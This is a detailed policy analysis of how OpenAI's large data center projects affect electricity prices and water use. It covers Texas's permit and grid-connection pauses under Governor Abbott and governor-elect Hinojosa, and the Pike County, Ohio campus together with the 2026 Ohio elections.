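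All three studies also stop in 2024, before PJM's record capacity prices began with the 2025–26 delivery year. The findings on retail prices and the market monitor's multibillion-dollar figures therefore mostly cover different periods, and they contradict each other less than the headlines suggest.

Data centers probably did little to raise the average household's bill up to 2024, and may have lowered it, because many utilities had spare capacity. That is less true now, because PJM can't buy as much capacity as it needs and a gigawatt campus is much larger than most of the data centers in these studies. Rhodium Group, a research firm, accepts that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally, but says that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM and contributed to a shortage of grid equipment.

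Researchers also disagree about how costs are divided among customer classes. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* reports that residential bills rose about 27% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 19% for businesses and industry, and attributes the gap partly to cost-allocation methods that shield large users. That is hard to reconcile with EPRI's finding of no cost shifting, although the gap reflects all large users, not just data centers.

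OpenAI has an interest in who is found to pay these costs. It belongs to the Data Center Coalition, an industry group that commissioned *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and Patel, 2026), a review of the research by the consultancy E3. Axios reported that the coalition planned to take the results to Congress and regulators. The studies the review draws on are better evidence than the review itself, though the coalition's funding does not make it wrong.

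### What a $1 billion upgrade costs each customer

In a hypothetical case, a utility with two million other customers spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data center. If the data center pays 38%, the remaining $620 million comes to $310 per customer. Spread over 30 years, that is about $10 a year, plus interest and the utility's return. One such upgrade is hardly noticeable on a bill, but ten would add about $100 a year before interest and return, which would be a political problem for the utility.

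Many utilities now use large-load tariffs, which are prices and conditions that apply only to very large electricity users. They usually require a long contract and a minimum payment, even if the customer uses less power than it planned. A tariff that charges the data center the full $1 billion brings the cost to other customers down to zero, but only if the data center stays long enough to pay. Suppose it pays in equal parts over 20 years:

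| Arrangement | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% share | $380 million | $620 million | $310 |
| Full cost, stays 20 years | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Full cost, leaves after 5 years, no exit fee | $250 million | $750 million | $375 |
| Full cost, leaves after 5 years, exit fee covers the balance | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |

If the data center leaves early without paying an exit fee, customers are worse off than under the 38% split, assuming shareholders absorb none of the loss and no new tenant arrives. An exit fee prevents this only if the company can pay it, so utilities often also ask for collateral. Dominion Energy, which serves the most data centers in the country, has told its regulator that tariffs with such terms can't eliminate the risk of a customer leaving, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

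Making data centers pay for every transmission upgrade would not lower wholesale electricity prices. In the main Texas case, it would remove at most 0.52 cents of the 1.64-cent increase. The other 1.12 cents comes from competition for the same power and would remain even if data centers paid all their own bills in full.

The remedy for this part is more supply. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the regular capacity auction and buy capacity for them separately. Lichtenberg reported that, according to the credit rating agency Moody's, other US markets already require large new customers to sign supply contracts that pay for new generation, while PJM "socializes new build costs across all customers". A promise to pay for electricity, such as OpenAI's in January, therefore protects households much better if it includes new power plants that open when the data center does.

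### Water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and water is a cheap way to remove that heat. In evaporative cooling, some of the water turns to vapor and carries the heat away, so the operator has to keep replacing it. Evaporating a liter removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 100 MW data center that removed all its heat this way would lose about 3.6 million liters a day, or nearly a million gallons.

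Closed-loop cooling sends the same water past the chips repeatedly. If fans cool the pipes with outside air, as in a car radiator, the site needs little water after the first fill. OpenAI has promised closed-loop or other low-water systems at its Stargate sites, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs*. The term can mislead because some data centers with a closed loop around the chips also have an evaporative cooling tower outside, which consumes water. A town should therefore ask how much water the whole site will take on its hottest day.

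Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity, especially in hot weather, and power plants use water too. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.75 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, supplying 100 MW to a data center that used no water itself would still take about 1.8 million liters a day, half as much as the evaporative data center uses. Wind power, solar power, and gas turbines without a steam cycle need almost no water. A company's figure for water used on site doesn't include the water used to generate its electricity.

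The water at the power plant may come from a different river in a different state, so adding the two figures is not much use to a host community. National totals aren't much use either. A million gallons a day is little for a large city on the Great Lakes, but it could exceed what a small town's wells or treatment plant can spare. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water in hot weather, when residents and farms do too, so a town with enough water over the year can still run short in August. If it has to build a bigger treatment plant, residents face the same question about who pays as they do with a substation.

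## Texas: Stargate and the governor-elect's moratorium

Texas has three of the seven Stargate sites in Epoch AI's April survey, and their planned 4.4 GW is a little under half the total. Texas is also where the election could affect OpenAI soonest. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott on 3 November, has promised to stop approving data centers until the Legislature passes laws on them. She takes office on 19 January 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

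### The three sites

Abilene is the most advanced site, and all eight of its buildings are probably running by now. But a photograph from 26 August in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026) shows parts of the campus still under construction.

SB Energy is still building its 1.2 GW data center in Milam County. The company's co-chief executive, Hossfeld (2026), told Abbott in an August letter that it would invest about $150 billion in Texas over five years. The total is nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Abilene site, but it also covers power plants and a research facility, and Hossfeld did not say how much was for Milam County.

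The largest of the three is Vantage's 2.0 GW campus in Shackelford County, which is called Frontier.

Natural gas is a large part of the power plan. In March, three Democratic senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why the company had chosen gas over wind, solar or nuclear power for Abilene, Frontier and sites in two other states. They did not ask about Milam County. Their letter, on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), gives Frontier's size as 1.4 GW. That is probably IT capacity, since applying Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 gives about 2.0 GW.

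Despite its promise of low-water cooling, OpenAI gave no water figures for any of the three sites when it wrote to Abbott in August.

### How both parties turned

Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" during a visit by Google's chief executive in November 2025, Bickerton reported. Local officials were among the first to break with Abbott's policy. Hill County passed a moratorium in May 2026, apparently the first in Texas, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That month Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, argued for a temporary moratorium in the Fredericksburg Standard (2026). In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt one, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

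On 10 June, Governor Abbott told the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates electricity companies, to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026).

Hinojosa went further on 23 July, when her campaign called for an emergency order to halt data centers until the Legislature met and pointed out that Abbott could summon lawmakers immediately (*Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Eleven days later Abbott stopped new grid connections. The timing suggests that he was partly responding to her, though members of his own party had been pressing him since May.

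Both candidates had good reason to compete over the issue. The Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas polled 1,200 registered voters from 5 to 13 August and asked about a data center in their own community. Bickerton reported the results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 41% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% |
| Somewhat support | 20% |
| Strongly support | 10% |
| Don't know | 14% |

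The August poll's margin of error was 2.83 points, so the 57% opposed to data centers were clearly a majority, though a smaller one than the 71% Gallup found nationally in March. The same Texas poll had Abbott ahead of Hinojosa, so opposition to data centers was widespread but not yet enough to beat him.

When the University of Houston polled likely voters in Texas in October, 79% favored limiting how many data centers the state can have (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*). This result doesn't show that opinion hardened over the autumn, because the pollsters asked a different question of a different group.

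### What Abbott stopped

Some accounts of Abbott's policy mention only a halt to environmental permits. He stopped grid approvals as well, in a separate order:

- On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the main Texas grid, and said none could move forward until it was complete. The order went to the PUC and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) sets out its terms.
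- On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the state's water planning board had finished their audits, as Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, reported.

Neither order was a ban. In *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), the law firm Jones Day described the August order as a pause on pending approvals. The order did not affect data centers that were already operating, according to *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, by the law firm Linklaters.

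The grid order covered every data center in the queue. ERCOT also postponed "batch zero", a study of the transmission lines that new projects would need, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Companies had asked to connect about 474 GW, more than five times Texas's record demand, and data centers accounted for roughly 90% of it. OpenAI's three sites, at 4.4 GW, are equivalent to about 1% of the data center requests. Abbott was responding to the whole industry, including many projects that will never be built.

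The September order covered projects that the grid order might not. A data center with its own gas plant may be able to start without a grid connection, but the plant needs an air permit from TCEQ.

TCEQ did not immediately stop permitting data centers after Abbott ordered a pause. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It then suspended the permits and shut down its automated filing system so that staff would have to review applications on paper.

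The halt on environmental permits for data centers is already over. On 13 November, ten days after Abbott lost, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and TCEQ resumed its reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

That is hard to reconcile with Abbott's September order, which required completed audits and said TCEQ would need to consider the findings. ERCOT had heard from 93% of 465 projects by early November and plans to report its full findings on 10 December. Public Citizen objected that TCEQ had resumed without showing communities the results or explaining how it would use them, and called on the commissioners to resign.

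The November notice concerned only environmental permits, so the pause on grid connections still appears to be in force. It may end before Hinojosa's inauguration. The PUC is due to discuss ERCOT's findings on 17 December, and if it treats the audit as complete, grid approvals could resume during Abbott's last month or so in office.

### OpenAI's letter to Abbott

OpenAI wrote to Abbott on 7 August, four days after the grid order, and published the letter on 10 August. Abbott announced the same day that the company would comply with the state's standards, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026). Weber's *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (2026) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon made their own pledges.

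In the letter, OpenAI made five commitments:

- It would pay its own way, so that households and small businesses did not bear the costs of infrastructure for its projects.
- It would work with utilities and ERCOT to support new power generation, and operate responsibly when the grid is under stress.
- It would minimize water use and give priority to efficient cooling, including closed-loop systems.
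- It would work with host communities on noise, light, traffic, setbacks and emergency response.
- It would give the state and communities accurate information on electricity, water and public incentives.

The payment promise is the firmest, but OpenAI limited it to "OpenAI-developed projects". Crusoe, Vantage and SB Energy are developing the three Texas sites, so on a literal reading the promise may not cover any of them. The commitment to support new generation, which would hold down wholesale prices, is vaguer. OpenAI did not say how much generation it would support, who would pay for it or when it would open. OpenAI also wrote that Abbott's standards largely matched what it was already doing, which, if true, means the letter did not commit it to changing much.

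Hinojosa's campaign attacked the companies' support for Abbott's plan in *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026), arguing that when companies cheer for rules, "the rules were written for them, not for Texans". The statement also listed seven contributions to Abbott, totaling just under $3 million, from people with interests in data centers. None of the donors works for OpenAI, and neither the statement nor Hinojosa's July call for a moratorium names the company.

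Data center companies would welcome weak rules, but they might also welcome strict rules that they already meet and their rivals don't, so her inference is too quick. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, to which OpenAI belongs, hoped the audit would "showcase the good actors", according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026). Companies whose data centers are already running also have less to fear from a pause than competitors still waiting to connect. Hinojosa's campaign made a stronger point when it asked what would happen if the companies did not comply, since the letter contains no penalty.

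### Hinojosa's conditions and Abbott's

In July, Hinojosa set out six priorities for the Legislature. One concerns non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar signers, often local officials, from revealing details of a project. The table compares her priorities with Abbott's June and August orders, other measures and campaign promises.

| Issue | Hinojosa | Abbott |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Stop data center companies from using NDAs | Developers must tell regulators about subsidies, power, water and ownership |
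| Household bills | Companies must prove households won't pay more for electricity or water | Data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure that serves them |
| Labor | Require union labor and restore safety rules | No requirement in the August order |
| Subsidies | End them | Disclose them now; end the state tax break through the Legislature |
| Water | Cancel the force of any water contract that threatens a community's supply | Disclose use, source and cooling method; penalties for past violations |
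| Local say | Communities decide "if and how" data centers come | Disclose noise, light and setback measures; keep data centers out of "rural Texas neighborhoods" |

Abbott and Hinojosa are closest on subsidies. Fortune reported that Abbott promised while campaigning to take away a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. Hinojosa wants to stop subsidies altogether.

Hinojosa's test for household bills is much harder to pass than Abbott's, though the two sound alike. Abbott's June order deals with the cost of equipment, while Hinojosa's test also covers "hidden costs", including those of transmission and new capacity. The Texas model by Zhou and colleagues showed that paying for equipment does not stop wholesale prices from rising. A large data center that draws on the grid could probably pass Abbott's test by paying for the equipment, but to pass Hinojosa's it might have to bring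 enough new generation to offset its own demand. If regulators applied her condition literally, few gigawatt projects could meet it in the next few years.

Abbott's audit would inform the state, but not necessarily nearby residents. A county official who has signed an NDA could still be unable to tell them who is behind a project, even after the developer has told ERCOT. OpenAI did not mention NDAs in its August letter, though it has made a separate promise about them.

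Local control may be the part of Hinojosa's plan that matters most to OpenAI. She would let local officials negotiate with developers or reject projects, according to her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature* (2026). Fortune noted that Texas counties, unlike those in many other states, have no zoning authority. A data center outside city limits can therefore avoid the local votes that have stopped projects elsewhere. If lawmakers gave counties that power, OpenAI would need local consent for future rural sites.

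### What a governor can do alone

Abbott issued his orders as letters to agencies, over which a Texas governor has limited control. The governor appoints the commissioners who run the PUC and TCEQ, but they serve staggered six-year terms. Under the state constitution, governors can dismiss only their own appointees, and only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Hinojosa will therefore start with commissioners Abbott chose. She can appoint new environmental regulators as the current members' terms end, a power Martin and Baddour (2026) emphasized in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*.

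This could make a moratorium imposed by letter weaker under Hinojosa than it was under Abbott. The 35 permitting actions happened even though Abbott had appointed TCEQ's commissioners.

Hinojosa's other option is the emergency order she urged Abbott to issue. At a virtual news conference in July, she said that he "has the power to do it today", The Texas Tribune reported. Texas law gives a governor's orders the force of law during a declared disaster, and it defines disasters to include droughts and energy emergencies. It is doubtful that data centers waiting for approval would qualify, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to sue.

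Most of her conditions need legislation. Lawmakers would have to repeal the sales tax exemption they expanded in 2015, ban NDAs, require union labor, change the law on water contracts and give counties a veto. The PUC can do more on its own about household bills, but its chairman, Thomas Gleeson, asked the Legislature in July for more authority over the industry, Cobler reported. Miller, who had wanted a moratorium since May, complained that without legislation Abbott's August order was "all hat and no cattle".

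The Legislature meets on 12 January, a week before Hinojosa takes office, and its regular session ends on 31 May. Her moratorium is supposed to last until lawmakers pass what she calls "real protections" (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Texas legislators pass many of their bills in the last weeks of a session, so the pause could last four months or more even if they pass the protections. If they don't, she will have to extend the moratorium, lift it or call a special session.

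The Dispute Index reported that Democrats will control the state House. A bill must also pass the state Senate, where Republicans had the majority before the election and only about half the seats were on the ballot. If Republicans kept that majority, the laws most likely to pass are those Abbott also wanted, on infrastructure costs and the tax break. A union labor requirement would be much harder to pass.

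### Which OpenAI projects are exposed

Before the election, Hinojosa told the Abilene television station KTAB that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits", Bickerton reported. That should not affect the buildings already running at Abilene. OpenAI would need new approvals only to add buildings or gas turbines there.

Shackelford County and Milam County are harder to judge. TCEQ regulates stormwater runoff from construction sites as well as air pollution, so the developers presumably had at least some of their permits before they started work. But both campuses are unfinished, and projects this large usually need several approvals during construction. Air permits are especially important for Frontier because it plans to use gas. The Milam County campus is at risk if SB Energy still needs a grid approval or a power plant permit.

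The moratorium's effect depends largely on whether Hinojosa treats a permit for the next building on an existing campus as new. If she does, she could stop work that is partly done, and the developers would argue that they had invested relying on earlier approvals. If she doesn't, the moratorium would mostly affect sites where construction has not begun.

Those later sites are the most exposed. They include any that OpenAI wants to add in Texas and any SB Energy data centers that do not yet have approvals. OpenAI can look for land in other states, as it did when it dropped the Abilene expansion, but it would have to start again with a new utility and new local officials.

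Financial analysts saw more risk for OpenAI's partners and rivals. Baird Equity Research named Oracle, which is involved at Abilene and Frontier, among the companies a moratorium could hurt. Morgan Stanley listed MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital among the developers most exposed to Texas, but none of them is developing any of the three sites.

### Replies since the election

After Hinojosa's victory, the Data Center Coalition said its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index. President Trump, who had criticized Abbott's milder policy in August, said he would work with states that wanted the projects. He has less leverage in Texas than in most states because ERCOT's grid lies within Texas and is largely outside federal regulation.

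Hinojosa has maintained her position. At a press conference on 5 November, she said that Texas needed to "stop what we are doing with data centers" until it had laws to protect residents (Quasim, 2026, *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*). Her team did not immediately respond when The Texas Tribune asked about TCEQ's decision to resume permits. Until she takes office on 19 January, developers can try to get the environmental permits they still need, and a moratorium on "new permits" might not cover any that TCEQ issues before then.

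## Ohio: the Pike County project and the Senate race

Ohio Republicans lost the governorship and Jon Husted's Senate seat on 3 November, as Raw Story reported in *Sherrod Brown topples Husted as Ohio Republicans lose Senate and governor* (2026). Like Hinojosa in Texas, Democratic governor-elect Amy Acton has called for a moratorium on data centers, but Acton's would apply only if developers failed to meet certain conditions. OpenAI's largest planned data center, in Pike County, will probably still need some of its permits when she takes office on 11 January 2027.

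### A campus on and around a uranium plant

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near the village of Piketon, enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001, much of that time for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which owns the land, is still cleaning up radioactive and other contamination and expects to continue into the next decade. In 2025 the department put the plant on a list of 16 federal sites where it might invite companies to build data centers, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. SB Energy broke ground there in March 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would be the tenant.

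Much of the campus will be on private land outside the old plant site. In May, SB Energy applied for a state permit to build on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland, and said it had not decided how to divide the buildings between that land and the plant site, according to WOUB's *A company’s plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*. SB Energy's federal filing, *Portsmouth Data Center*, lists 2,700 acres of private land. The economists Gabriel Lade and Jialiang Chen, quoted in WKKJ's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026), expect most of the campus to be on private land.

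Accounts of the project's size also differ. OpenAI's 8 GW covers only the computers, while the Department of Energy describes a 10 GW data center. If 10 GW is the peak demand of the whole site, cooling and other equipment would take 2 GW, which is less than Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 implies. But according to a county fact sheet quoted in Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026), the 10 GW is "AI compute capacity" and OpenAI would get only the majority of it. If so, there could be a second tenant, and total demand could exceed 10 GW.

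Nvidia's support for the project worries some economists. The campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, so Nvidia is helping to finance a customer for its own products. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School said the companies were "basically all bankrolling each other", according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. If AI revenue disappoints, OpenAI and its guarantor, Nvidia, could get into financial trouble at the same time. Nvidia's credit support covers only the first 4.25 GW, a little over half of what OpenAI has agreed to lease.

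### Ten gigawatts of new power plants

SoftBank and SB Energy plan 10 GW of new generation, including at least 9.2 GW from natural gas, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade deal that lowered US tariffs on Japanese goods. SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations, which it is building with the utility AEP Ohio.

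The plan has three main stages:

1. The first 800 MW of data center capacity opens in 2028, largely on AEP's existing equipment.
2. The first 2 GW of gas generation starts by the end of 2028.
3. The data center and the gas plant both grow to about 10 GW. OpenAI expects the buildout to finish in 2032.

If the data center opens before the gas plant, PJM will have to supply it from a market already short of capacity. Once the first gas units are running, the campus could generate more than twice the power it needs, which might help hold prices down. That surplus would shrink as more buildings opened.

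SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised to "generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). But gas plants have to stop for maintenance, so 10 GW of plants cannot supply 10 GW of computers and cooling all year. The campus will sometimes have to use power from the grid or cut its own demand. The Department of Energy says the campus will reduce its use or supply backup power in emergencies, which would help on the days when a shortage is most dangerous.

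On paper, this plan is stronger for ratepayers than OpenAI's promises in Texas, because it pays for the wires and adds supply. Its weakness is timing. Gas turbines are scarce, though SB Energy has reserved delivery slots, and the state has not yet approved the plant. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses large power plants, will hold a public hearing in Piketon on 10 December, WKKJ reported.

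### What SB Energy and OpenAI have promised

In August, OpenAI (2026) forecast 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 long-term jobs. In March, the Department of Energy had expected more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years and more than 2,000 operating jobs. Inside Climate News reported that the higher figures include future phases and related parts of the project. None of these figures is a hiring commitment.

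The promises differ a good deal in how firm they are:

| Promise | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lease about 8 GW for 20 years | OpenAI | Signed; OpenAI pays only for finished capacity |
| Pay for $4.2 billion of transmission | SB Energy | Commitment announced in March, when a special electricity rate was still to be agreed |
| Pay for faster cleanup of the old plant | SB Energy | Part of its agreement with the Department of Energy |
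| Create 35,000 construction and 2,500 long-term jobs | OpenAI, SB Energy | Forecast |
| Use little water and help pay for local water works | OpenAI | Public pledge; no water figures or budget yet |
| Give $40 million each to the community | SB Energy, OpenAI | SB Energy has a community agreement; OpenAI has made a public pledge |
| Pay local governments $3 billion to $4 billion | SB Energy | Non-binding term sheet |

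The lease and the federal agreement are contracts, but Pike County is not a party to either, so it probably could not enforce them. The whole development also still depends on permits and financing.

OpenAI valued the combined community benefits at more than $160 million. Slightly over half of that, $84 million, is credits for college students throughout Ohio to use Codex, its coding tool. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and few of the students live in Pike County.

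The payments to local governments are much larger. Pike County (2026) set them out in a term sheet that its commissioners approved on 18 November. Salley reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (2026) that the lawyers had finished the document at 1:30 that morning and that the commissioners first saw the full text at the meeting. The county's lawyer told them no money would be paid until both sides signed a definitive agreement.

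Most of the money depends on how many buildings SB Energy completes. The term sheet assumes 17, and the main payments are:

- **Property tax:** SB Energy would pay about $5.4 million a year for each operating building for 15 years, in return for a full exemption from property tax on the building. It would also pay $120 million in the first few years, whether or not any building was running.
- **Upfront capital:** It would pay $100 million each when construction financing closed for the first, third and fifth buildings, if a new port authority exempted construction materials from sales tax.
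- **Sales tax:** It would guarantee $5.9 million to $8.8 million a year for each operating building for 15 years. The conditions depend partly on talks with the state.

These payments come to between $3.3 billion and $4.05 billion with all 17 buildings, about $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion with six, and about $600 million with two. The smaller totals matter because the current permit applications do not cover the whole campus. State filings in October showed six buildings, according to Salley's *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026), and the federal permit now under review covers two.

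The property tax deal is hard to judge without knowing what the buildings would otherwise owe. If the local tax came to 1.5% of market value, for example, a building worth $360 million would owe $5.4 million a year. A building for nearly 500 MW of computers may well be worth more, even without the computers. In that case the county would be giving SB Energy a discount, though this might be sensible if the company wouldn't build there otherwise.

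Tony Montgomery, one of the commissioners, has suggested that the campus might not stay viable that long. He asked in July how the county could avoid being "stuck with a bunch of buildings" it could not use. The annual payments cover operating buildings, so they offer little protection if one closes early.

### Objections in Pike County

In July, more than 100 residents came to SB Energy's first open house on the gas plant, and Inside Climate News found no organized opposition. The county has one of Ohio's lowest median household incomes and one of its highest unemployment rates. Gina Doyle, a retired healthcare worker who opposes the project, said almost everyone had worked at the uranium plant or was close to someone who had, and that people wanted to see the site in use again.

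On 24 November, the commissioners invited comments on the term sheet. Residents spoke about contaminated land, noise, water, relatives who had died of cancer, and letters from people who wanted to buy their homes, as Salley reported in *Do our lives not matter?* (2026). John Oberle, a lawyer for the county, told them that "nothing has been decided".

The meetings are weak evidence that opposition grew between July and November. Buckeye Country 105.5 reported a November crowd of about 100, similar to the July turnout. People who object to a project are also more likely to speak at a formal comment session than at an open house with posters.

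Oberle said the project would bring 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers, roughly as many people as now live in Pike County. Even if only a fraction were there at once, they would compete with residents for housing and add traffic to rural roads.

OpenAI has a good plan for limiting water use at the data center, but the plan does not cover the gas plants. The data center will use closed-loop cooling with air-cooled equipment, and OpenAI expects its ongoing water use to be similar to that of an office building with the same number of people. At the gas plants, some of the turbines will be paired with a steam cycle. With cooling towers, those units would evaporate about 18 million liters a day for each gigawatt they generated around the clock. Air cooling would avoid most of this evaporation, so residents also need to know how the gas plants will be cooled.

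The history of contamination also complicates the case for reusing the site. SB Energy's money could speed up the cleanup, but residents who blame the uranium plant for illness have reason to want independent testing before anyone disturbs the soil. Building on old industrial land spares some farmland, though much of the new campus will still be built on farmland.

### What federal ownership changes

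Federal ownership removes some local control, mainly over taxes and the choice of tenant. WOUB reported that SB Energy would owe no property tax on the plant site because the Department of Energy owns the land. The department, not the county, decided to lease the site for a data center. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*, about a similar project in Kentucky, described federal land as a way for developers to avoid permitting fights and community backlash.

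That is only partly true in Pike County. A spokesman for the Ohio Power Siting Board said the consensus at the board was that state authority still applied, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*. SB Energy also needs a permit from Ohio's environmental agency because construction on the private land would affect streams and wetlands.

Building on the same private land requires a federal permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) announced in June that the project would join a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes their timetable. The program does not exempt projects from review. Two of the four processes were complete in late November, and the rest should finish by 29 January 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology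 Campus* (2026). The Corps had obtained an extension in September.

State law limits local control over the gas plants more than federal ownership of the land does. A certificate from the siting board overrides local zoning, so the county and its townships could not veto a plant the board had approved, even on private land.

Pike County's main leverage is therefore the tax exemption SB Energy wants for its data center buildings. The exemption is worth most on private land, where the company would otherwise owe property tax, so the county would have less leverage if SB Energy moved more of the buildings onto federal land.

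### Brown and Husted

Data centers were barely an issue for the Senate candidates in 2025, according to Gearino's *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (2026). Brown released two ads in July that appealed to opponents of data centers, Parks reported in *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (2026). The argument intensified in August when OpenAI joined the Pike County project, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026).

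Husted was an easy target because he had been lieutenant governor while Ohio was trying to attract the industry. He appeared in that role at a Google announcement in June 2024, and Brown's ads attacked his stance on data centers throughout the summer, according to Donaldson's *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). The ads were presumably part of the $140 million that Democratic-aligned groups spent on the issue nationally.

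Husted's main answer was the bill on power costs he introduced in July. It was weaker than his promise to make technology companies pay, because it would only have required state regulators to consider standards that charged the largest users for the costs of their power, and the regulators could have rejected those standards.

Brown also wanted technology companies to pay for their own power. The candidates disagreed about who was responsible for the projects already under way and whether Ohio should keep paying companies to come. Both called for more oversight, but neither supported a full halt to construction, according to The Highland County Press' *Ohio US Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. Brown's victory therefore does not give him a clear mandate to stop the Pike County campus.

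Brown led Husted 48.5% to 46.6%, with 88% of the estimated vote counted, when CNN called the race, according to Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (2026). The margin was small enough that data centers could have decided the race, but so could many other factors. Before the vote, the political scientist David Niven told Newsweek that the biggest factor was Trump's falling popularity. Zuckerman and Tobias, in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (2026), credited Brown's emphasis on affordability, which includes electric bills.

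Ohio has one of the country's largest data center disputes, but it moved toward Democrats by less than the country did. Trump won the state by 11.2 points in 2024, so Brown's 1.9-point lead is a shift of about 13 points, compared with almost 17 in the national House vote. This does not suggest that data centers gave Brown an unusual boost, though comparing a presidential race with a Senate race is crude, and Brown might have done worse without the issue.

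### Acton's conditions

Acton said on 27 July that she would support a moratorium if developers did not meet requirements on costs, union labor, transparency, environmental standards, community benefit agreements and development, according to Henry's *Ohio gubernatorial candidates highlight data center plans* (2026). Signal Cleveland reported that she also favors former industrial sites for data centers. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the Pike County project.

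The project could meet several of her requirements. SB Energy has a community benefits agreement, has promised to pay for transmission and has signed a memorandum with building trades unions. Part of the campus is on the kind of land she prefers. The transparency requirement may be harder to meet, since the commissioners voted on a term sheet they had only just seen. The use of so much farmland also weakens the case that the project reuses an industrial site.

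Her opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised an order on his first day in office to halt approvals until data centers met his own conditions, including free electricity for nearby homes, the Tribune Chronicle (2026) reported. OpenAI would have faced new demands in Ohio whichever candidate won.

As governor, Acton will appoint members of the Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity rates. But the five commissioners serve staggered terms, so replacing them all would take years. She can probably influence the Power Siting Board sooner, because its voting members include several state agency heads appointed by the governor. If the board has not ruled on the gas plant by 11 January, her appointees could take part in the decision.

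She will also have to deal with Ohio's sales tax break for data centers. Governor Mike DeWine left its future to his successor, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). The decision affects Pike County, where the term sheet's sales tax guarantee is meant to preserve some local revenue if SB Energy receives the state exemption. If Ohio ended the exemption, the county might collect the tax as usual, but the campus would cost more to build.

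### The petition to ban large data centers

A citizens' campaign wants to go much further than Acton or Brown. Nick Owens, a lawyer from Brown County and a lifelong Republican, leads it, as Hsu reported in *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026). Its proposed amendment to the state constitution would ban the construction of data centers with a monthly demand or peak load above 25 MW, according to the Geauga Maple Leaf's *Grassroots Group Pushes Statewide Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers*. The first phase of the Pike County project would be 32 times that limit. Several Ohio towns adopted the same limit in November.

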